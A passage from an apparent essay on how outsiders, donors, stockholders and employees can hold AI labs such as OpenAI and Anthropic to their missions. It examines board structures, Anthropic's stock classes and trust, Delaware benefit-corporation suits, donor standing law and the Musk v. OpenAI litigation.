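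The Foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano as a director in September 2026 fits the labs' argument unusually well. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, so he can listen to the company's directors without taking on their duty to investors. He is also willing to criticize the company publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI catastrophically "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

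OpenAI may have needed to appoint someone like Christiano to meet a deadline. By Not For Private Gain's count, the number of Foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board could be as low as two one year after the recapitalisation, up from one at the start. Christiano arrived in the eleventh month, although OpenAI could easily have met the deadline with someone who worried less in public. He also has only one vote on the Foundation's board. If his colleagues outvoted him, he would normally have to keep the company's secrets, and the public might never learn that he had objected.

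Christiano would be able to do something few other critics of OpenAI can, which is to sue his fellow directors on the charity's behalf, if the California law described earlier covers a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. But he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he did not ask anyone to trust OpenAI because he was on the board. His advice is good, and it is a reason not to rely on inside representatives alone.

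### How other stockholders could remove a director

The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, and so can stockholders by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors who they think care too much about the mission.

At present, investors could remove a director against the Foundation's wishes only if Microsoft and nearly all the other investors agreed. This assumes that every share carries one vote and that the stakes are still roughly what they were in October 2025. Removal takes two-thirds of all votes, and the Foundation has 26%, so about nine in ten of the remaining 74% would have to go against the director. Microsoft has about 27%, and without it the other investors have only 47%.

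Even then the Foundation would choose the replacement. On a board of nine, investors could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could fill those seats with people who shared the removed directors' views. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to keep her seat.

Bracy's point about the Foundation selling its ordinary stock also needs qualifying, given this arithmetic. The Foundation could still appoint directors after a sale, but the other stockholders could remove them more easily. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, the other stockholders would need about 74% of their own votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, it would have no votes to cast against a removal.

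### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described it as the first publicly traded company of its kind. Before the sale, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, which describes who controls the company.

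The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which NDTV Profit and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both describe. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a Class N, but it is almost the opposite of OpenAI's because its holders have practically no votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
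| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Google and Amazon each hold stock worth more than $100 billion but have no general vote. Public investors can vote, but they cannot outvote the seven founders, who together own about a tenth of the company and hold 50.1% of the votes through Founder LLC. If Founder LLC opposed a proposal, it would fail even if every holder of Class A stock voted for it. The founders would keep their 50.1% even if they sold stock or the company issued more. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of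 them can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

Anthropic defends this by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement has some merit, because investors who wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner could not vote the founders down, and neither could a hostile buyer. But the public has no more power over the founders than the investors do, so it has to hope that their judgment stays good. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders.

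### Counting the seats on Anthropic's board

The trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal. The founders effectively choose the other three because they control the general vote.

Accounts of the prospectus differ slightly on how freely the trust can fill its four seats. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* both describe a plain power to elect and remove a majority of the board, but thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. Anthropic's filing status with Nasdaq favours the simpler description. The company has claimed to be a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules, on the ground that the trust can elect a majority of its directors. The formal count is therefore four seats for the trust and three for the founders.

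Control of the fourth seat could still decide a dispute. If the trust can fill all four of its seats freely, it can outvote the founders' three directors. If it needs someone else's agreement to fill the fourth, it can rely on only three votes, the same as the founders. The director in the fourth seat would then have the deciding vote, and the trust might be unable to replace her with someone more sympathetic.

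The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would. This extra step makes a sudden dismissal like Altman's less likely, which was one of its purposes. It also means that trustees worried about an imminent release would have to find a director willing to act, and might have to recruit one first.

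The trust's majority, which was meant to let outsiders hold Anthropic's managers accountable, also exempts the company from Nasdaq's usual rule that independent directors oversee nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles them, according to a Reuters report that KSL published. But the board's safety and risk committee has no founders on it. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

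According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees would vote through their Class E stock, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees brought back a chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders against the trustees without having to make that threat.

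This seriously limits the trust, though there are good reasons for a limit. A small group of trustees with no money at stake could wreck a company through stubbornness or bad advice. Giving more votes to employees who have pledged more stock also favours people who have less to gain from a higher share price. But founders and employees may share a blind spot about their own work. The trust is most useful to the public when everyone at Anthropic is confident that a model is safe and the trustees are not, which is also when insiders are most likely to unite against the trust.

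The founders' special share and the employees' special stock will both lapse once most of the founders have gone, which should give the trust much more power. Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, a method companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers. If the trust's share ever passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions and meet their usual duty to balance interests, but nobody independent would choose most of them.

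### Whom the trustees answer to

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If the trustees had to decide whether Anthropic's engineers were wrong about a dangerous model, they would probably have to rely on other people's technical advice. Christiano, who could have judged this himself, was a trustee in 2023 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

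The public has no part in choosing the trustees. Under the design that Anthropic published in 2023, sitting trustees elect new ones, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that the trust was an experiment that it might need to correct. The need for an override is understandable, but stockholders are a strange group to give it to, because Anthropic created the trust partly to protect its mission from their financial interests. Under the listed company's structure, the founders and employees have the leading role in overruling the trustees.

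The trust also differs from the museum in the earlier example, whose trustees the attorney general can sue. Anthropic set up its trust as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its purpose matches the company's. As its lawyers described the agreement in 2023, Anthropic and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough could enforce it, but members of the public could not. If the trustees stopped paying attention, only the company they were supposed to watch and those investors could take them to court.

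The trustees can still replace directors without asking a court, and they can do their job without waiting for someone to sue them. Their reputations are also at stake. But the public cannot make them act, so the trust represents the public only to the extent that the trustees conscientiously look after its interests.

### What stockholders can enforce

Except where OpenAI's mission-only rule applies, the directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic have only a PBC's ordinary duty to balance. Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets out this duty and makes it fairly easy to satisfy. A director satisfies it if she was informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same section, the directors' public benefit obligations do not create a duty to members of the public. A person harmed by a model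 might be able to sue under some other law, but she cannot sue on the ground that the directors struck the wrong balance.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the public benefit corporation form as allowing directors to pursue profit and the public's interests at the same time. "Allowing" is accurate, because the law protects directors who give up profit for the mission but gives the mission much less protection when directors prefer profit. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that serving its public benefit might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so investors who complain about lost revenue will have a weak case. Supporters who complain about a neglected mission face the same test, which is lenient toward directors.

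Under section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must also together own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

The difference is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. The statute counts only outstanding shares, not employees' options and similar rights. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and 2% of them would be worth about $22 billion, or about 265 million shares. Dario Amodei has about 245 million, so he could not have met the threshold alone if Anthropic had stayed private at that value. Amazon and Google could have, but they seem unlikely to sue Anthropic for putting too much weight on profit.

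Because Anthropic is listed, the threshold for suing its directors for neglecting the mission is $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Two hundred supporters with $10,000 each could reach it by pooling their holdings. The listing has let far more people sue, though it may well also weaken the mission, as people often expect, by bringing in investors who care about the next quarter's results. The legal claim belongs only to stockholders, so someone who gave Anthropic political support but owns no stock has no claim.

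Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace how it trains and releases its models and take whatever time it needed to be confident of their safety. He also vowed not to bend to business or political pressure, the article reported. thezvi, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Suppose that a year after the listing, Anthropic releases a powerful model over its safety team's objections because a competitor is about to release one, and the two hundred supporters want to hold the company to Amodei's promise.

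Proving that the company broke its promise would not be enough for the supporters to win, since section 365 requires directors to balance competing interests and does not turn a chief executive's remarks into a separate duty. The supporters would need to show how the directors made the decision, and could ask to inspect board minutes before suing. If the minutes showed that the directors read the safety team's report, discussed the danger to the public and decided that a short delay would achieve little, the suit would probably fail, even if the directors were wrong. The supporters would have a much better chance if the board never saw the report, or if a director who voted for release had a large personal interest in the competitor's failure. An ordinary holding of Anthropic's own stock would not usually count as a conflict, since under section 365 owning stock does not create one by itself.

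If the supporters won, a judge could declare that the directors had breached their duty and order them to reconsider. She could also block a release that had not yet happened, but the supporters would have to learn of it in time, which is the problem inside representatives are supposed to solve. Damages are unlikely because Delaware companies commonly protect directors from paying for breaches that do not involve bad faith or disloyalty, and section 365 does not treat a failure to balance as either one unless a director has a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. In a derivative suit, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, any money would go to Anthropic, not to the people the model had harmed. The supporters would normally also need to have owned their stock when the board made its decision.

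A suit could still be worth bringing because it might force the company to reveal how its board discussed safety, and directors who expect a judge to read their minutes have a reason to discuss it properly. But the same directors would keep their seats unless the trust or the founders removed them.

OpenAI Group was still private when Anthropic listed, so its stockholders needed the full 2% to sue. At the $1 trillion valuation that Bracy mentions as possible, that stake would be worth $20 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation each have more than enough stock. But if the Foundation sued OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the public benefit, most of its own board would be among the defendants. If OpenAI Group listed, the $2 million threshold would apply to it too, and a few former employees who had kept their stock could then sue without relying on the Foundation.

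## The view that donors should be able to sue

OpenAI's early donors gave money to a charity and own no stock in OpenAI Group, so they cannot sue as stockholders. Some lawyers and judges think the gift itself should entitle a donor to sue if the charity abandons the purpose the money was given for. In January 2026, a federal judge held that Elon Musk had that right against OpenAI.

Large donors are well placed to notice a broken promise. They have usually discussed the gift with the people who run the charity, and they have the emails. They also care what happens to the money, whereas a deputy attorney general may have thousands of charities to watch and no particular interest in theirs. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about a commercial venture that OpenAI was planning and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that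 they had paid to gather talent in an open project so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the email in her January ruling, which FindLaw publishes.

Supporters of donor suits also argue that people will give less if charities can ignore the terms of a gift. Musk argued this after he lost his case, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. It is probably true of some donors, but others can protect themselves without going to court. Musk gave $5 million a quarter, and stopped in 2017 when he began to suspect that his co-founders wanted a profit-making company. Giving in instalments gives a donor some power until she has paid the last one. A right to sue matters more after that, when the charity has all the money.

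### What the law lets a donor do after a gift

Traditionally, a donor who has completed a gift has no right to sue over it. She has given the money away, often taking a tax deduction for it, and has no more say over its use than any other member of the public. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its Second Restatement of Trusts (1959) allowed the attorney general, a trustee or anyone with a "special interest" to enforce a charitable trust, but expressly excluded the donor and her heirs.

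It makes some sense to limit donors' right to sue, because donors can change their minds, quarrel with the people they funded, or leave heirs who never cared about the cause.

The rule can also be hard on donors. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport*, decided by the Connecticut Supreme Court in 1997, the foundation had given the university about $250,000 for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The university spent money on nursing students, then closed its nursing school, and the foundation alleged that its gift had ended up in general funds. It sued to make the university restore the scholarship fund or give the money to another charity. The court never considered whether the university had misused the gift, because it held that the foundation had no standing. The foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift, and the court found that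 the state's statute on charitable funds did not give it one.

In 2005, a California court allowed a donor to sue because of its gift agreement. L.B. Research and Education Foundation had given $1 million for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA's medical school, to support basic scientific research. If UCLA broke the conditions, the money would pass to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco, or to another school after that. The foundation claimed that UCLA had failed to appoint anyone qualified, and UCLA answered that only the attorney general could sue. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, the Court of Appeal treated the gift as a contract with a condition attached, which the donor could enforce like any other party to a contract. It added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a charitable trust. The foundation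 would not have recovered its money by winning, so it is hard to argue that it sued for gain.

In the New York case *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), an appeals court went further, allowing a suit on behalf of a dead donor over the attorney general's opposition. R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million to the hospital in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre. After he died, the hospital announced that it would sell the centre's building, and his widow, Adele, learned that it had moved millions of dollars from his gift into its general funds. The attorney general investigated and settled with the hospital. Adele Smithers thought the settlement inadequate and sued for the estate, and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss her case. The appeals court reasoned that a donor may be more vigilant than an attorney general and that both could enforce the gift's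 terms.

These decisions come from different states, and only Connecticut's comes from a state's highest court, so much remains unsettled. A donor who put her conditions in writing, and named another charity to receive the money if the first one broke them, should have a reasonable chance of being allowed to sue. If she relied on a shared understanding, she needs a court that agrees with the New York judges.

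### Donors who sit on the board

A donor who is also a director can avoid most of this uncertainty, because California has let directors sue their fellow directors since *Holt* in 1964. Justice Roger Traynor also wrote in *Holt* that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust, although he did not have to decide whether they could sue.

Under *Turner v. Victoria*, a director who loses her seat can continue a lawsuit only if she filed it while she was still on the board. Musk left OpenAI's board about a year before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, so he could not sue over it as a director.

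Gonzalez Rogers strengthened the position of directors in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that section 5142, California's list of permitted plaintiffs, did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. She rejected the argument because a court need not apply the law of the state of incorporation if another state has a closer connection to the dispute. She reasoned that California did, since OpenAI had built up its charitable assets there, ran its business there and had allegedly breached its duties there. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but an OpenAI Foundation director who wanted to sue her colleagues could now cite it.

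### What Musk gave and what he claimed

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and later added Microsoft. The best figure for how much he had given OpenAI is about $38 million, which Gonzalez Rogers listed among the undisputed facts in January 2026. It includes $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so is about five of his quarterly payments. His early court filings put the total at more than $44 million, and his lawyer put it at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025).

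The judge found only a series of emails, with no contract or gift document that set out conditions for Musk's donations, Courthouse News reported. When she asked why he had given so much without a contract, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk and Altman had been very close at the time.

The emails are still fairly good evidence. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about a possible for-profit company and who would control it, Musk told the others to leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, a director who worked for Musk. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if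 three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Musk's own conduct complicates the story. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would have funded it. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* noted that the judge also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. He said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that it had abandoned both. He also alleged fraud, saying that Altman and Brockman had reassured him while planning the opposite, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He initially argued that the emails amounted to an implied contract as well, which was his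 closest argument to the contract reasoning in *L.B. Research*. But the judge required him to narrow his case, and in October 2025 he dropped that argument and chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion. The higher figure is almost 4,000 times what he gave OpenAI.

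### Why the attorney general would not join

Musk tried to bring California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into the case by naming him in the complaint. At the end of January 2025 Bonta asked the court to remove him, partly because the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution restricts federal lawsuits against states, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

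Musk also asked Bonta's office to join his lawsuit voluntarily, and it refused in a letter of 14 April. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office said that Musk had not adequately shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a consortium led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. The lawyer also pointed out that labour groups, charities and former OpenAI employees opposed the conversion. Musk's side asked the office to reconsider, but in June a supervising deputy, Caitlin Noble, answered that no statute provided for reconsideration, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over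 on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

Bonta's reasons for staying out of Musk's suit concerned Musk, and the attorney general's office did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises. The office was investigating OpenAI at the time and obtained the 2025 agreement six months later. An attorney general who hoped to negotiate with OpenAI had good reason to keep away from a plaintiff who had just tried to buy it. But supporters of donor suits can argue from the same facts that the official with the clearest right to sue preferred to negotiate, so a donor who thought the negotiations would achieve too little needed his own way into court, as Adele Smithers had.

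### The rulings on Musk's standing

Musk's claims on the nonprofit's behalf had failed for lack of standing. He also sued on his own behalf as a donor, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of his donations. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject those claims without a trial, arguing that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust.

The judge disagreed, relying mainly on the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Trusts. In 2012 the institute reversed its exclusion of donors by adding the "settlor", the person who creates a trust, to the list of those who may sue. OpenAI said that California had not adopted this change. The judge replied that the state's courts regularly consult the Third Restatement, and that *L.B. Research* had allowed a donor's suit before the institute changed its position. She also found some evidence that Musk had attached conditions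 to his gifts, which would give him a special interest in the trust.

Her reading of California law is reasonable, though a higher court might reject it. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court followed the Second Restatement, which still excluded donors, and it has not directly decided since then whether being a donor is enough to sue. If Musk appeals, OpenAI could raise the point again as another reason to uphold its victory.

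OpenAI also argued that Musk had never given it the money directly. His early gifts went through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and later advises the charity that runs the fund where to send the money. The money no longer belongs to the donor, and the charity may legally ignore the advice.

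In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a federal appeals court rejected a donor's suit over excessive fees on his donor-advised fund. OpenAI argued that Musk should lose for the same reason. Gonzalez Rogers thought his case was different because Pinkert had complained about his fund's fees, while Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money for breaking the terms attached to it. Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI, and they had done so. She warned that if using an intermediary ended a donor's rights, courts would hear far fewer cases over charitable trusts. Many wealthy people give through these funds, so this part of her ruling could affect many other donors.

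Musk still had to prove that his gifts had created a trust. A gift can create one if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general work. The judge held that a condition can be valid even if it matches what the charity already does, and she left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had imposed his two conditions.

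She had called this question a "toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring. In the same order, according to Local News Matters, she accepted that the public suffers serious harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion, and she offered to hold a trial on the charity claims that autumn. The trial began in April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring.

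### A deadline that passed while OpenAI was still changing

A donor in California had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when she discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk filed in August 2024, so his trust claim was late if he knew enough, or should have, before August 2021. For his unjust enrichment claim, the cutoff was August 2022. International Business Times gives a cutoff of November 2021 for a third claim, evidently the one against Microsoft, which became a defendant in November 2024.

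The events below come mostly from the undisputed facts in the January ruling.

| Date | Event | Effect on the trust claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects a for-profit plan and stops his quarterly gifts; Altman and Brockman reassure him | OpenAI later argued that he knew enough by now |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP | Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, then moves nearly all its intellectual property and its staff there | If this was enough warning, the claim expires in March 2022 |
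| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and complains in public that Microsoft has captured OpenAI | If this shows that he knew, the claim expires in September 2023 |
| February 2022 | Altman shares a restructuring plan with Microsoft; one aim is to end the nonprofit's formal control | Donors know nothing about it |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | Musk says he learned the truth in 2023 |
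| August 2024 | Musk sues | In time only if he neither knew enough nor should have before August 2021 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces that it plans to end the nonprofit's control | The case is already in court |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes a revised restructuring | Trial is six months away |

Musk had some support for his claim that he learned the truth late. Altman had written to him in 2019 that OpenAI LP's investors understood they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI's own witness later said the total cap on investors' profits was more than $250 billion, which they would receive before the nonprofit got the rest. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or how much property had left the nonprofit. But Musk had received the draft terms in 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in 2019. His September 2020 complaint about Microsoft must have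 been especially awkward for him, since a three-year filing period starting then would have ended eleven months before he sued.

If a court treated the announcement as fair warning, a smaller donor who read it in March 2019 would have had to sue by March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about a month after Altman privately shared his new plan with Microsoft. OpenAI would have told the court that returns were capped, the nonprofit's board was in charge and investors had agreed to put the Charter first. It could plausibly have argued that nothing had gone wrong yet. If she had waited until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would lose control, OpenAI could have argued that she was almost three years late.

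The three-year deadline for donors suits a single event, such as the sale of a painting, better than a change like OpenAI's, which took more than six years. The attorney general has ten years to sue over the same breach, so donors have much less time even though supporters of donor suits expect them to be more alert. Deadlines are still useful, because witnesses forget and investors eventually need to know that nobody will undo the deal.

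A donor could still argue that the October 2025 restructuring was a new breach, which would give the donor until October 2028 to sue. California courts sometimes allow a separate deadline for each new wrong, and Bonta's promise not to object does not bind donors. OpenAI would no doubt answer that it had only completed a change donors had known about since 2019. No court has ruled on whether the restructuring was a new breach.

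### The verdict and the appeal

Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, which would follow only if Musk won, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The nine jurors had only an advisory role because a judge makes the final decision on claims of this kind. On 18 May 2026, they unanimously found that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were filed too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day. She told the court that substantial evidence supported it and issued a written order on 20 May.

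No court has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. The jury found that the claims were filed too late and, as instructed, stopped without answering the questions about what OpenAI had done. The judge dismissed the claims on the same ground. Both sides have since made claims that the jury did not endorse. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when.

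Musk announced he would appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the judge has finished the whole case, and his antitrust and advertising claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so he could appeal sooner. When Mondaq's Chinese legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* described the case, some time after 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted that request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

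If he appeals, he will mostly be contesting what he knew and when. The judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win because that was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

### When the donor is a competitor

Musk made his own lab, xAI, a plaintiff in the same lawsuit. Removing Altman and unwinding the restructuring would have helped xAI a great deal, whether or not it benefited humanity. OpenAI called the suit part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, and OpenAI (2025) had already filed counterclaims. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in another antitrust case. They settled with Apple in September 2026 but continued the case against OpenAI, Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

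A donor's claim can be true even if the donor has a bad motive for suing. The public can read Brockman's notes and Scott's email because Musk had the money and determination to take OpenAI to court. An ordinary donor with purer motives could hardly have afforded the case, and Bonta's long investigation has produced no comparable public record.

A bigger worry is that a competitor might later trade the claim for a business advantage. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. The mediation is confidential and covers every claim that has no final judgment. Musk could therefore drop his appeal over the charity in exchange for something xAI wants, and the public beneficiaries would get nothing. Nobody has reported such an offer, but a person who owns a claim can usually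 settle it on terms that suit him.

Courts or legislators could reduce this risk and still let donors sue. They could require the attorney general's consent to any settlement, and send any money recovered to the charity or to another with the same purpose. A rival would still benefit from the delay and from its competitor's legal bills. That seems tolerable if a judge can throw out weak claims early, though *Musk v. OpenAI* took 21 months to reach a verdict that decided only whether the claims were filed in time.

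Even a donor with no business interests may want something that would hurt the public. One of Musk's alleged conditions was that OpenAI's technology be open source. If a court had enforced that condition by ordering OpenAI to publish a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, hospitals might have been much less safe. An attorney general acting for the public beneficiaries has to consider that risk, while a donor may care only about the terms of his gift.

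### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, took a different approach. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. That grant and Musk's gifts make up about half of the $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI later counted. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, took on oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work.

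Musk had also been a director, but he left the board in 2018 and kept paying OpenAI's rent for more than two years. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, so he could ask for the terms and vote on them, and he did not have to prove what anyone had promised him in an email. If he had thought that moving the nonprofit's property was a breach of trust, he could probably have sued as a director soon afterward.

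The seat's effect is hard to judge. OpenAI created the for-profit arm anyway, and Karnofsky did not object publicly. He may have agreed that the lab needed more capital than donors would provide. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, so bargaining for a seat did not prevent a conflict of interest either. By then the three-year grant had ended, and Open Philanthropy had no further payments to withhold.

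A future donor to a nonprofit lab could ask for a board seat and a written agreement like the one in *L.B. Research*. The agreement would require regular reports, give her an express right to sue and name another charity to receive the money if the lab broke its terms. She would be much better protected than Musk was. But the agreement would normally cover only her gift, and a lab that can raise billions from investors might decide that handing her $30 million to the other charity was a cheap way to escape her conditions.

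## The view that employees guard the mission

The case for employees as guardians of the mission starts from their bargaining power. A lab needs its researchers, because few people know how to train a leading AI model and competitors are keen to hire them. Donors lose their bargaining power once they have handed over their money, and a lab that can raise billions from investors can do without any one of them.

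Employees also learn about problems early. An engineer may see a model misbehave weeks before the directors hear about it, while California's attorney general might have to wait until his next quarterly meeting. She may also have written the safety team's report herself, so she wouldn't need to demand it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees like her see AI's risks first.

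Many employees support the mission too. OpenAI used its mission to recruit researchers in 2015, and some of them presumably turned down better pay elsewhere. Unlike most donors, employees are still involved with the lab when it decides whether to stick to its mission.

An employee who thinks her lab is breaking that promise can refuse an assignment, but most American employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. She can resign, though she loses the access that made her useful. She can also criticise the lab publicly if her contracts allow it, report it to the authorities, or support someone else's lawsuit.

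Employees can also organise. US labour law requires a company to bargain with a union over pay, hours and working conditions, but usually not over what it sells or when. A union at OpenAI could insist on negotiating severance agreements, but could only request a change to a model's release date. The company might still agree if enough hard-to-replace employees threatened to leave. OpenAI's staff made that threat in November 2023, without a union, demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman.

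### The staff letter of November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody doubted that a large majority had signed. The signatories wanted the remaining directors to resign and Altman and Greg Brockman to return, or they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had just hired him. The board agreed to take him back that week.

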